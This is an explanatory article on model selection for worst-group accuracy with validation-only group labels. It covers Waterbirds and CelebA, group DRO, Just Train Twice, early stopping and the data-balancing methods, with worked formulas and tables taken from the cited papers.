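# Group labels in the validation set only: model selection for worst-group accuracy

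## Groups, worst-group accuracy and where the group labels sit

Model selection for worst-group accuracy means choosing, from several trained classifiers, the one with the highest accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Developers do this because a classifier can be right nearly all the time and still fail on some recognisable kind of example. Detecting such a failure requires group labels, which record the subgroup each example belongs to. In a common version of the problem, only the validation set, a smaller set of examples held out from training, has these labels.

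The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. Each image shows a bird cut from its original photograph and pasted onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, so the four groups differ greatly in size: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. These counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), but its table appears to swap the two class names and the two background names, so it lists the smallest group as landbirds on water. Sagawa and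 colleagues give it as waterbirds on land.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and reported an average test accuracy of 97.3%. The model correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. It therefore misclassified more than a quarter of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, which the average accuracy does not show.

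The test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues report an average that weights each group by its share of the training data. Liu and colleagues' four group accuracies, weighted this way, give the 97.3% average. Landbirds on land get 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land get 1.2%. If the model had misclassified every waterbird on land, the average would have fallen by less than a point, to about 96.5%. Without the reweighting, the same model would score about 86% on the test set, where half the images have mismatched backgrounds.

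### Attributes, groups and the worst-group measure

An attribute is a property of an example other than its class, such as the background of a bird photograph. A group, written $g = (a, y)$, is the set of all examples that share the same attribute $a$ and class $y$, so two bird types on two backgrounds make four groups. Group labels identify the group each example belongs to. A minority group has few training examples and usually breaks the prevailing pattern, as waterbirds on land do.

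That pattern is a spurious correlation, a link between attribute and class that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. On Waterbirds, a rule that used only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but wrong on every image in the two minority groups.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *NeuronTune* (2025), a paper on reducing reliance on spurious correlations, writes it as a minimum, which for a classifier $f$ and a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$ is

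$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{Acc}(f, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ stands for the test examples in group $g$. Other papers work with the worst-group error, which is one minus this quantity. The same formula applies to a validation set, provided that set has group labels.

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so a model with a WGA of 90% has an overall accuracy of at least 90% however the group proportions shift, as long as the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. This guarantee covers only the defined groups. A bird classifier may have a high WGA over backgrounds and still fail on photographs taken at dusk.

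A model with high WGA can also have faults that WGA doesn't measure. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, found that models with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any class. For example, the task in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, is to identify blond hair. Its training set has 1,387 blond men and 66,874 men who are not blond. A model that labeled men blond more readily would do better on the smaller group, but if it got just 3% of the larger group wrong, it would mislabel about 2,000 men as blond, which is more than the total number of blond men.

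### Two training objectives

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;=\; \min_{\theta} \; \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the same sum sorted by group, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is their average loss. ERM needs no group labels; the sum is sorted this way only to show how little a small group counts. Waterbirds on land, for example, have a weight of 0.012. Small weight doesn't fully explain poor accuracy on a small group, because a large network can fit all 56 of those images exactly and still fail on new ones. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' runs, ERM reached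 100% training accuracy in every group but only 60.0% test accuracy on the worst group.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average over groups with a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L_g(\theta).$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) prepares a model for any mixture of the groups that might turn up in use. A model's loss is highest on a mixture made up entirely of its worst group, so group DRO minimises the loss of that group. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group a weight. At every step it raises a group's weight according to that group's current loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model with a step proportional to that group's weight. A group with high loss therefore has more effect on training until its loss falls. Training requires a group label on every example, but the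 finished classifier needs only the image.

Sagawa and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not fit) over the same range for group DRO and ERM. Group DRO reached a WGA of 91.4% on Waterbirds, against 63.7% for ERM, and 88.9% on CelebA, against 47.8%. Its average accuracy was lower than ERM's, at 93.5% against 97.0% on Waterbirds and 92.9% against 94.9% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an upper bound on the performance expected of methods that lack group labels for the training set.

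The ERM figures themselves deserve some suspicion, because "ERM" specifies a training objective but not the hyperparameters or how the model is selected. Its reported WGA on Waterbirds is 60.0% or 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues', 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues', and 57.3% in Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026). The 60.0% comes from one standard setting trained for 300 epochs (passes over the training data). For the 85.5%, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter combinations and kept the model with the best WGA on the validation set. A method that beats ERM in one paper may therefore do no better than the ERM baseline in another.

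### The standard datasets

Four datasets recur in this literature. The two image datasets are the ones on which most of the comparisons below turn.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest training group | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 1,199 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 19,867 |

In CelebA the attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. Liu and colleagues' ERM model had an average accuracy of 95.6% but classified only 47.2% of blond men as blond.

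MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and a model must decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence contains one of these words and follows from the first. CivilComments consists of online comments to classify as toxic or not, with mentions of eight demographic identities as attributes. Its official split in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data, has 269,038 comments for training and 45,180 for validation. Yang and colleagues list only 148,304 training comments, so different papers may report CivilComments results based on different data.

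The smallest group does not always have the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues' ERM model scored 80.4% on the smallest group but 67.9% on a slightly larger one, neutral pairs with a negation word. Finding the worst group reliably therefore requires measuring accuracy on each group, which takes group labels, rather than just counting training examples.

### Three cases of label availability

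Researchers divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to compare the resulting models, which may differ in learning rate, training time or the strength of regularisation (measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). They hold back the test set until the end, when they use it to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new examples. A benchmark's test set must have group labels because WGA can't be computed without them. The training and validation sets have group labels in some settings but not in others.

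Yang and colleagues distinguish three cases. Where attributes are known in both the training and the validation set, a developer can train with group DRO and select models by WGA. Where attributes are known only in validation, training cannot use the group labels, but the developer can use them to compare the trained models. Just Train Twice (JTT), which upweights the examples that a first, briefly trained model got wrong, belongs here. Where attributes are unknown in both sets, a method that balances groups can only balance classes. Yang and colleagues call this case the hardest and the most realistic.

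*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses this division, sorting its competitors into "group-supervised" methods such as group DRO, "validation-group-supervised" methods such as JTT, and "unsupervised" methods such as ERM. These names can mislead in two ways. First, some validation-group-supervised methods use the validation set for more than comparing finished models. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), for example, trains the last layer of a network on the labelled validation examples. Second, a method that trains without group labels may still use them in tuning. Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so their 72.6% for ERM depends on validation group labels.

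The main reason to label groups only in the validation set is that labeling takes a lot of work. To label CivilComments by group, annotators have to read each comment and mark every demographic identity it mentions. Liu and colleagues point out that the validation sets supplied with the four datasets are 2 to 10 times smaller than the training sets. Labeling the validation set instead of the training set means labeling a quarter as many images on Waterbirds and about an eighth as many on CelebA. They also note that someone must first suspect a particular spurious correlation and define the groups to match, which may be the difficult part in a real application.

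The shortage of group labels in the benchmarks is artificial. All four datasets have attribute information for the training examples too, but researchers withhold it from the methods under test. For two of the datasets, this information took almost no effort to obtain. The backgrounds in Waterbirds were chosen when the dataset was built, and a program can find the negation words in MultiNLI by searching the text. CivilComments is closer to the situation the setting is meant to represent, because crowdworkers annotated its demographic mentions by hand.

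## How a model is chosen by its worst validation group

Worst-group selection uses the validation group labels to decide which trained model to keep:

1. Train one model for each hyperparameter setting, using only the inputs and class labels of the training set.
2. Save checkpoints during each run, for example after every epoch. Every checkpoint of every run is a candidate.
3. Run each candidate on the validation set and compute its accuracy on each group separately.
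4. Take the lowest of these accuracies as the candidate's score.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of candidates, $f_c$ the classifier that candidate $c$ stands for, and $V_g$ the validation examples in group $g$. The rule keeps

$$c^\star = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathrm{Acc}(f_c, V_g).$$

Average-accuracy selection puts the overall validation accuracy in place of the minimum, so it needs no group labels.

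The list of candidates can be long. For ERM on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters, also called $\ell_2$ regularisation) and trained for up to 300 epochs. Saving a checkpoint after every epoch would give up to 900 candidates. Sagawa and colleagues had already picked hyperparameters and checkpoints by worst-group validation accuracy in 2019, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows them.

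The worst group may differ between candidate models. If one model does worst on waterbirds on land and another on landbirds on water, the rule compares those two accuracies. Accuracy on the other groups doesn't affect the choice, so a model with 84% on every group beats a model with 83% on one group and 98% on all the others.

With many groups, worst-group accuracy becomes a noisy score because a single small group can lower it by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which uses style transfer to build image datasets with known group biases, tests a variant that averages accuracy over the three worst groups. In the settings with more groups, this variant led to fairer models on every dataset except Dogs. With only four groups it made no significant difference, which is unsurprising, since the average of three groups out of four is close to the average of all four.

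### Ranking models without training them

Worst-group selection uses group labels only to choose from a finite list of models whose parameters another procedure has already fixed. Group DRO, by contrast, uses group labels to adjust the parameters. Because worst-group selection only ranks models, it can use accuracy directly, whereas gradient training needs a smoother quantity such as the loss.

Selection therefore can only choose among the models that training produced. If no candidate classifies more than 65% of waterbirds on land correctly, adding validation labels will not produce one that does. When Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, they selected both models by the same rule, so the gap of nearly 28 points on Waterbirds came from the candidates, not the validation labels.

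The chosen model can also be worse than the best candidate, because validation scores are only estimates. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) therefore treats the highest *test* worst-group accuracy among all candidates as the most a method could have achieved with perfect selection. Computing this maximum requires a labelled test set, and using it to select a model would be cheating.

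Another weakness of the rule is that it scores each network as a whole. An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns the image into numerical features, and a last layer, which turns the features into a class. A candidate may score badly because of its last layer even though its encoder has learned features that separate the birds well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProME* that ranking candidates as they stand can discard such an encoder, so they fit a new last layer to every saved encoder and rank the resulting models by validation WGA. This procedure still doesn't use the group labels to train the encoder, but it does use them to help fit the last layer, so it combines selection with some training on the validation set.

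### When the two rules disagree

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can favour different models. Suppose a developer is choosing between two models using a validation set of 1,000 examples, with 950 from a majority group and 50 from a minority group.

| | Majority (950) | Minority (50) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% (931 correct) | 40% (20 correct) | 95.1% | 40% |
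| Model B | 94% (893 correct) | 84% (42 correct) | 93.5% | 84% |

Selecting by average accuracy picks model A, while selecting by worst-group accuracy picks model B. Model B has more than double model A's minority accuracy, with 22 more minority examples correct, but it gets 38 fewer majority examples right, so its total is 16 lower.

The outcome depends on how common the minority is. If its share of the validation set is $p$, model A's average accuracy in percent is $98(1-p) + 40p = 98 - 58p$ and model B's is $94(1-p) + 84p = 94 - 10p$. Model B has the higher average when

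$$94 - 10p > 98 - 58p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{4}{48} \approx 8.3\%.$$

Model A leads by 4 percentage points on the majority group, and model B leads by 44 points on the minority group. Average accuracy therefore favours model B only if minority examples make up more than 4/(4 + 44), or 4/48, of the validation set. In a set of 1,000, that is at least 84 examples.

Minority groups make up less than this share of the training data in the standard image datasets. Birds on mismatched backgrounds are 5.0% of the Waterbirds training set, and blond men are 0.9% of CelebA's. A validation set drawn at random from the same data would have about the same mix, so selecting by average accuracy would favour a model like A.

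The official Waterbirds validation set instead has half of each bird type on each background, like the test set, because Sagawa and colleagues wanted to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. With a 50% minority share, model A averages 69% and model B 89%, so selecting by plain average accuracy also picks B. A method that selects this way on the official set therefore benefits from group information without reading any group labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid the problem by reweighting the validation average to match the group proportions in the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do for the test average.

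With that correction, they found the same disagreement among real models. They trained four methods on Waterbirds, including ERM and JTT, each with several hyperparameter settings. For every method, the model with the highest average validation accuracy had lower worst-group accuracy on the test set than the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

### Just Train Twice

JTT is a good real case because its training never uses a group label, yet worst-group selection sets nearly all of its hyperparameters. The algorithm trains two networks, one after the other:

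1. Train an *identification model* on the training set with ERM, for only $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the *error set* $E$, which contains every training example that the identification model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from $E$ appears $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times and every other example once. The number $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ is the *upweighting factor*.
4. Train the *final model* on this new set with ERM.

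The final model's parameters $\theta$ therefore minimise

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

With $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 1$ this is ordinary ERM. The identification model has no further use once it has produced the error set.

Networks with limited training or strong regularisation tend to fit the groups in which the spurious correlation holds and misclassify the groups in which it fails, so the method can use their mistakes in place of the missing group labels. $T$ has to be limited because a network that has fitted every training example leaves the error set empty.

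Liu and colleagues used the validation group labels to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$, the learning rate, the weight decay and the final model's checkpoint, picking whatever gave the final model the highest WGA on the validation set. In their image experiments, the identification model used the same learning rate and weight decay as the final model. On Waterbirds they chose $T = 60$, $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 100$, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 1. The resulting model had a test WGA of 86.7%, about 14 points above their ERM model.

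### What the error set contained

Liu and colleagues afterwards used the withheld training group labels to check which Waterbirds examples JTT had upweighted. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ERM does worst. That group made up only 19.1% of the error set, but this is about 16 times its share of the training data.

The error set must have held about 260 of the 4,795 training images, given these percentages and the group sizes. The table shows Liu and colleagues' enrichment figures, which are how many times more common each group is in the error set than in the training set. The last two columns are estimates calculated from these figures, with $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} = 100$.

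| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share of training data after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | about 49 | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | about 69 | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | about 136 | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | about 4 | 13% |

Upweighting cuts landbirds on land from 73% of the training data to about 13% and raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 16%.

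More than half of JTT's error set on Waterbirds consists of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance is the cause, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT therefore partly corrects for a rare class on this dataset, in addition to finding birds on the wrong background.

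The particular images in the error set matter much less than the mix of groups. Liu and colleagues replaced each image with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only to 86%. The identification model seems valuable mainly because its mistakes come from the groups in useful proportions.

On the other three datasets, the error set captured between 67.1% and 96.9% of the worst group. MultiNLI had the weakest result, with a worst group only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data. It also had the smallest improvement over ERM, 4.7 points of WGA, compared with at least 11.9 on each of the others. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if JTT works by finding the worst group's examples.

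### Why $T$ needs tuning

Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds. WGA was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 and dropped outside that range, which they attribute to less informative error sets. An identification model that has barely trained makes mistakes for many reasons besides the background, while one that has trained too long has begun to memorise the minority images, so they drop out of the error set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured this second effect on Waterbirds and CelebA. As training went on, the identification model's errors covered a rapidly shrinking fraction of the examples that break the spurious correlation, at a rate that differed between the datasets.

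A good value of $T$ for one dataset may be a bad one for another. Liu and colleagues' search chose $T = 60$ epochs on Waterbirds and $T = 1$ on CelebA. CelebA is much larger, so each epoch involves more parameter updates, but this does not account for the whole difference. The learning rate was the same for both, and at the batch sizes they used, 60 epochs on Waterbirds come to about 4,500 updates and one epoch on CelebA to about 1,270.

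Without training group labels, a developer cannot tell whether $T$ was right by inspecting the error set. They can only train the final model and measure its WGA on the validation set, which makes the search slow. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues timed several methods on a dataset of coloured digits, the full search for JTT took the longest.

The published search for Waterbirds also limited its final candidates to $T = 40$, 50 and 60, all within the range that works. A developer with a new dataset would have to find that range first.

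### LfF and CVaR DRO

Most comparisons include two other methods alongside JTT. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time. One uses a loss that favours easy examples, and the other's training gives more weight to the examples that this biased network gets wrong. CVaR DRO (distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk) minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples that currently have the highest loss.

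LfF and CVaR DRO do not train on group labels, but each has a hyperparameter that Liu and colleagues chose by worst-group validation accuracy. For LfF it controls how strongly the biased network favours easy examples, and for CVaR DRO it is $\alpha$. On CelebA the chosen $\alpha$ was 0.00852, the share of the training set made up of blond men, the smallest group. Liu and colleagues added this value to the search by counting that group, which a developer without training group labels could not do.

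CVaR DRO and JTT both upweight examples with high loss, but CVaR DRO picks them again at every step, while JTT fixes its error set once. On Waterbirds, the examples that CVaR DRO upweighted at times included as little as 20% of the worst group, whereas JTT consistently upweighted nearly 90% of it. To test whether frequent updating caused the problem, Liu and colleagues changed JTT to recompute the error set while training the final model. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20, 86.8% with updates every 30, and 88.6% with updates every 50. They retuned all the hyperparameters for each interval, so even selection with validation group labels could not make up for updating too often.

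## Early stopping and regularisation

A single training run can produce both good and bad models for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA for 50 epochs and got a test WGA of 41.1%. With the same settings but only one epoch, they got 88.3%. ERM also scored 41.1% after the full run, so the choice of checkpoint mattered more here than the choice between group DRO and ERM.

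### The background first, then the exceptions

After one epoch of ERM on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a WGA of 6.7%. These are close to the 95% and 0% that a rule using only the background would get. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' general tendency to learn simple patterns before harder ones.

With more training, the network also starts to classify the minority images correctly. It can do this by learning what distinguishes the birds, which helps on new images. It can instead memorise details peculiar to individual training images, which raises training accuracy but does little for worst-group accuracy on the test set.

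*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds with ERM. Accuracy fell from 47.8% in training to 35.7% in testing on landbirds on water, and from 69.6% to 57.0% on waterbirds on land. These gaps of about 12 points in the minority groups compare with less than 1.5 points in both majority groups. The researchers then switched off up to three of the network's channels (the filters in its layers), choosing those with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 points on a minority group, but by no more than 2.2 points on a majority group. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable when they altered these channels, which suggests that the channels stored particular training images.

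Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, tested whether memorisation harms the worst group. They trained a network on CelebA with ERM, and its test accuracy on blond men levelled off at around 45%, well below its training accuracy. For each of 100 training images of blond men, they removed the most influential neurons until the network's answer for that image changed. Removing these neurons improved test WGA in about 75% of cases.

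They then designed a layer that confines memorisation to known neurons. A fifth of its neurons are active for every image, and each training image also uses its own random selection of the rest. With all neurons active, test WGA again levelled off at around 45%, but with the image-specific neurons switched off it settled at around 80%. This is better evidence than the gap between training and test accuracy, because it compares the same trained network with and without the neurons suspected of memorising.

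### Group DRO with and without regularisation

One might expect group DRO to avoid the problem, since it trains directly on the worst group's loss. But that loss also disappears when the network fits every training image. Losses are never negative, so if $L$ is the average training loss, the loss of a group with $n_g$ of the $n$ examples satisfies

$$L_g \le \frac{n}{n_g}\,L.$$

For waterbirds on land, $n/n_g$ is about 86, so an average training loss of 0.00001 guarantees a training loss below 0.001 on that group. ERM reaches this point without group labels. Group DRO then has almost no training loss left to reduce, even if the network does badly on new images from the group.

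Sagawa and colleagues compared three ways of training. The first used standard settings and continued until the network had fitted nearly all the training data. The second used stronger weight decay, 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA instead of 0.0001. The third kept the standard settings but stopped early, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first on the training set and then on the test set.

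| Dataset and training | ERM, train / test | Group DRO, train / test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 300 epochs | 100 / 60.0 | 100 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, 1 epoch | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA, 50 epochs | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100 / 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| CelebA, 1 epoch | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
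| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, 3 epochs | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

Early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy by 9 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues put the benefit of regularised group DRO at 10 to 40 points, which fits their comparison with a tuned ERM model, where the gains were 28, 41 and 11 points respectively.

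The same measures made ERM much worse on the image datasets. A regularised network cannot fit every training example, so the training objective determines which ones it fits poorly. Under ERM these are the smallest groups, because they contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO continues to fit them and loses a little accuracy on the large groups instead. No single stopping time therefore suits every method, since training for one epoch worked well for group DRO but very badly for ERM.

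With strong weight decay, Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable (from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds), so those results show the combined effect of both changes. On MultiNLI, the language model did about as well as before or worse with stronger weight decay.

Even with strong weight decay, the groups generalised differently. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test on the smallest group, but by only 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss and minimised

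$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right).$$

The extra term is largest for small groups, so training pushes their loss lower than the others'. Adding it raised test WGA from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The constant $C$ is another hyperparameter that requires validation group labels to tune. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best validation WGA, while $C = 4$ improved performance on the small groups but reduced it too much on the large ones.

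### Four ways to balance the data

A simpler alternative to group DRO is to train with ERM on balanced data. Idrissi and colleagues tested four versions, which balance classes or groups, using subsampling (discarding data) or reweighting (changing how often training draws each example). Balancing classes requires only class labels, but balancing groups requires group labels on the training set.

| Method | Procedure | On Waterbirds |
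|---|---|---|
| Class subsampling (SUBY) | Discard random examples until every class is as small as the smallest | 1,113 images of each bird type remain |
| Group subsampling (SUBG) | Discard random examples until every group is as small as the smallest | 56 images of each group remain, 224 in total |
| Class reweighting (RWY) | Keep all the data, but draw from each class equally often | Training draws each waterbird about 3 times as often as each landbird |
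| Group reweighting (RWG) | Keep all the data, but draw from each group equally often | Training draws each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land |

Subsampling happens once, before training starts, so the network never sees the discarded images.

Group subsampling and group reweighting both remove, on average, the link between background and bird type from the data. As one would expect, they give similar models early in training. The models diverge later, which Idrissi and colleagues illustrate with an artificial problem small enough to analyse.

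### A toy problem where reweighting must stop early

Each example in the toy problem belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and has three kinds of feature:

- A core feature $x_{\text{core}}$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.15.
- A spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$, with the same spread but with mean $a$. The attribute $a$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ and has a correlation of 0.8 with the class in training, which means that it matches the class in 90% of examples.
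- 1,200 noise features, which have mean 0 and carry no information about the class.

The classifier is a logistic regression, a linear model that takes a weighted sum of the features. Its inputs are the spurious feature multiplied by 4, the core feature by 1 and the noise features by 20. A larger multiplier makes a feature faster to learn.

The core feature is sufficient to solve the problem. It has the wrong sign only if a draw lands 6.7 standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability of about $10^{-11}$. But ERM starts with the spurious feature, as its first step shows. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of $y$ times the feature. This average is $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. Leaving the noise aside, the resulting score in favour of the correct class is proportional to

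$$4 \times 3.2 + 1 = 13.8 \quad \text{for a majority example,}$$
$$-4 \times 3.2 + 1 = -11.8 \quad \text{for a minority example.}$$

After one step, the model classifies the majority correctly and the minority incorrectly. It then uses the noise features to fit the remaining 10% of the training set. With 1,200 noise features, each training example has a unique combination of values that identifies it. New minority examples have different combinations, so the model misclassifies them.

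Balancing the groups changes the first step because the attribute now matches the class in only half of the examples that training draws. The average for the spurious feature is therefore 0 instead of 3.2, while the core feature's average is still 1, so both group subsampling and group reweighting start by learning the core feature. Idrissi and colleagues found that both could reach good test WGA, but with reweighting it declined as training went on. Reweighting worked only when they stopped training at the iteration with the best validation WGA.

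### Why the weights lose their effect

The decline has a mathematical explanation. Let the margin $m_i$ be the score in favour of example $i$'s correct class, which is positive when the model is right. If example $i$ has weight $w_i$, logistic regression minimises $\sum_i w_i \log(1 + e^{-m_i})$. Once the margins are large, this is approximately

$$\sum_i w_i\, e^{-m_i} = \sum_i e^{-(m_i - \ln w_i)}.$$

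A weight of $w_i$ on a training example has the same effect as requiring an extra margin of $\ln w_i$. Group reweighting on Waterbirds gives a waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and $\ln 62$ is about 4.1, which is substantial when typical margins are 2 or 3. But a model that already classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its parameters, which increases every margin. When margins reach the hundreds, an extra 4.1 hardly matters.

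As training continues, logistic regression without regularisation approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Only those nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting the examples doesn't move the support vectors, so reweighted and ordinary training end up with the same classifier. Subsampling removes examples, probably including some support vectors, so it changes the final classifier even without regularisation.

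Regularisation preserves the effect of the example weights by keeping margins small. Weight decay penalises the large parameters that large margins require, and early stopping ends training before the margins grow large.

These results are proved only for linear models, but deep networks behave in much the same way. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios between the classes of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough epochs the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Weight decay restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this fading.

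However, practical training runs may stop far short of this limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained the last layers of networks on the four standard datasets and found that convergence to the maximum-margin classifier was extremely slow. The theory explains why the weights lose influence, but developers still need validation data to find out when the effect becomes serious.

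Subsampling has another advantage when the network is large. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that models with more than enough parameters to fit the training data tend to learn solutions that require memorising fewer examples. On the full Waterbirds training set, a network that relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 images, out of 4,795, on which the background misleads. Reweighting makes those images appear more often but doesn't add to their number. After group subsampling, the background is wrong for 112 of the 224 images, so relying on it is no better than guessing. In their experiments with very large models, subsampling the majority achieved low minority error, while upweighting the minority did not.

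### When each method reached its best checkpoint

Idrissi and colleagues observed similar behaviour on the standard datasets. WGA peaked early and then declined with group reweighting, class reweighting and group DRO, but was steadier with group subsampling, especially on Waterbirds. They trained for 360 epochs on Waterbirds and kept the checkpoint with the best validation WGA, averaging the chosen epoch over five runs.

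They also measured the effect of ruling out early stopping and allowing only the weakest weight decay, 0.0001. The last column gives the resulting drop in test WGA, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Best epoch on Waterbirds | Points lost with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 257 | 9.4 |
| JTT | 289 | 9.9 |
| Class reweighting | 109 | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 320 | 8.5 |
| Group reweighting | 3 | 12.0 |
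| Group subsampling | 175 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 6 | 10.3 |

These losses change the ranking of the methods. With full tuning, group DRO had the highest average WGA, at 80.5%, followed by group subsampling at 78.8% and group reweighting at 78.4%. With weak regularisation, group subsampling led with 77.3%, while group DRO fell to 70.2% and group reweighting to 66.4%. A developer who cannot tune the stopping time has good reason to prefer group subsampling, though it requires group labels on the training set.

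Class subsampling lost more than class reweighting, so discarding data does not by itself protect a model. Equalising the classes leaves most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can still do well in training by using the background.

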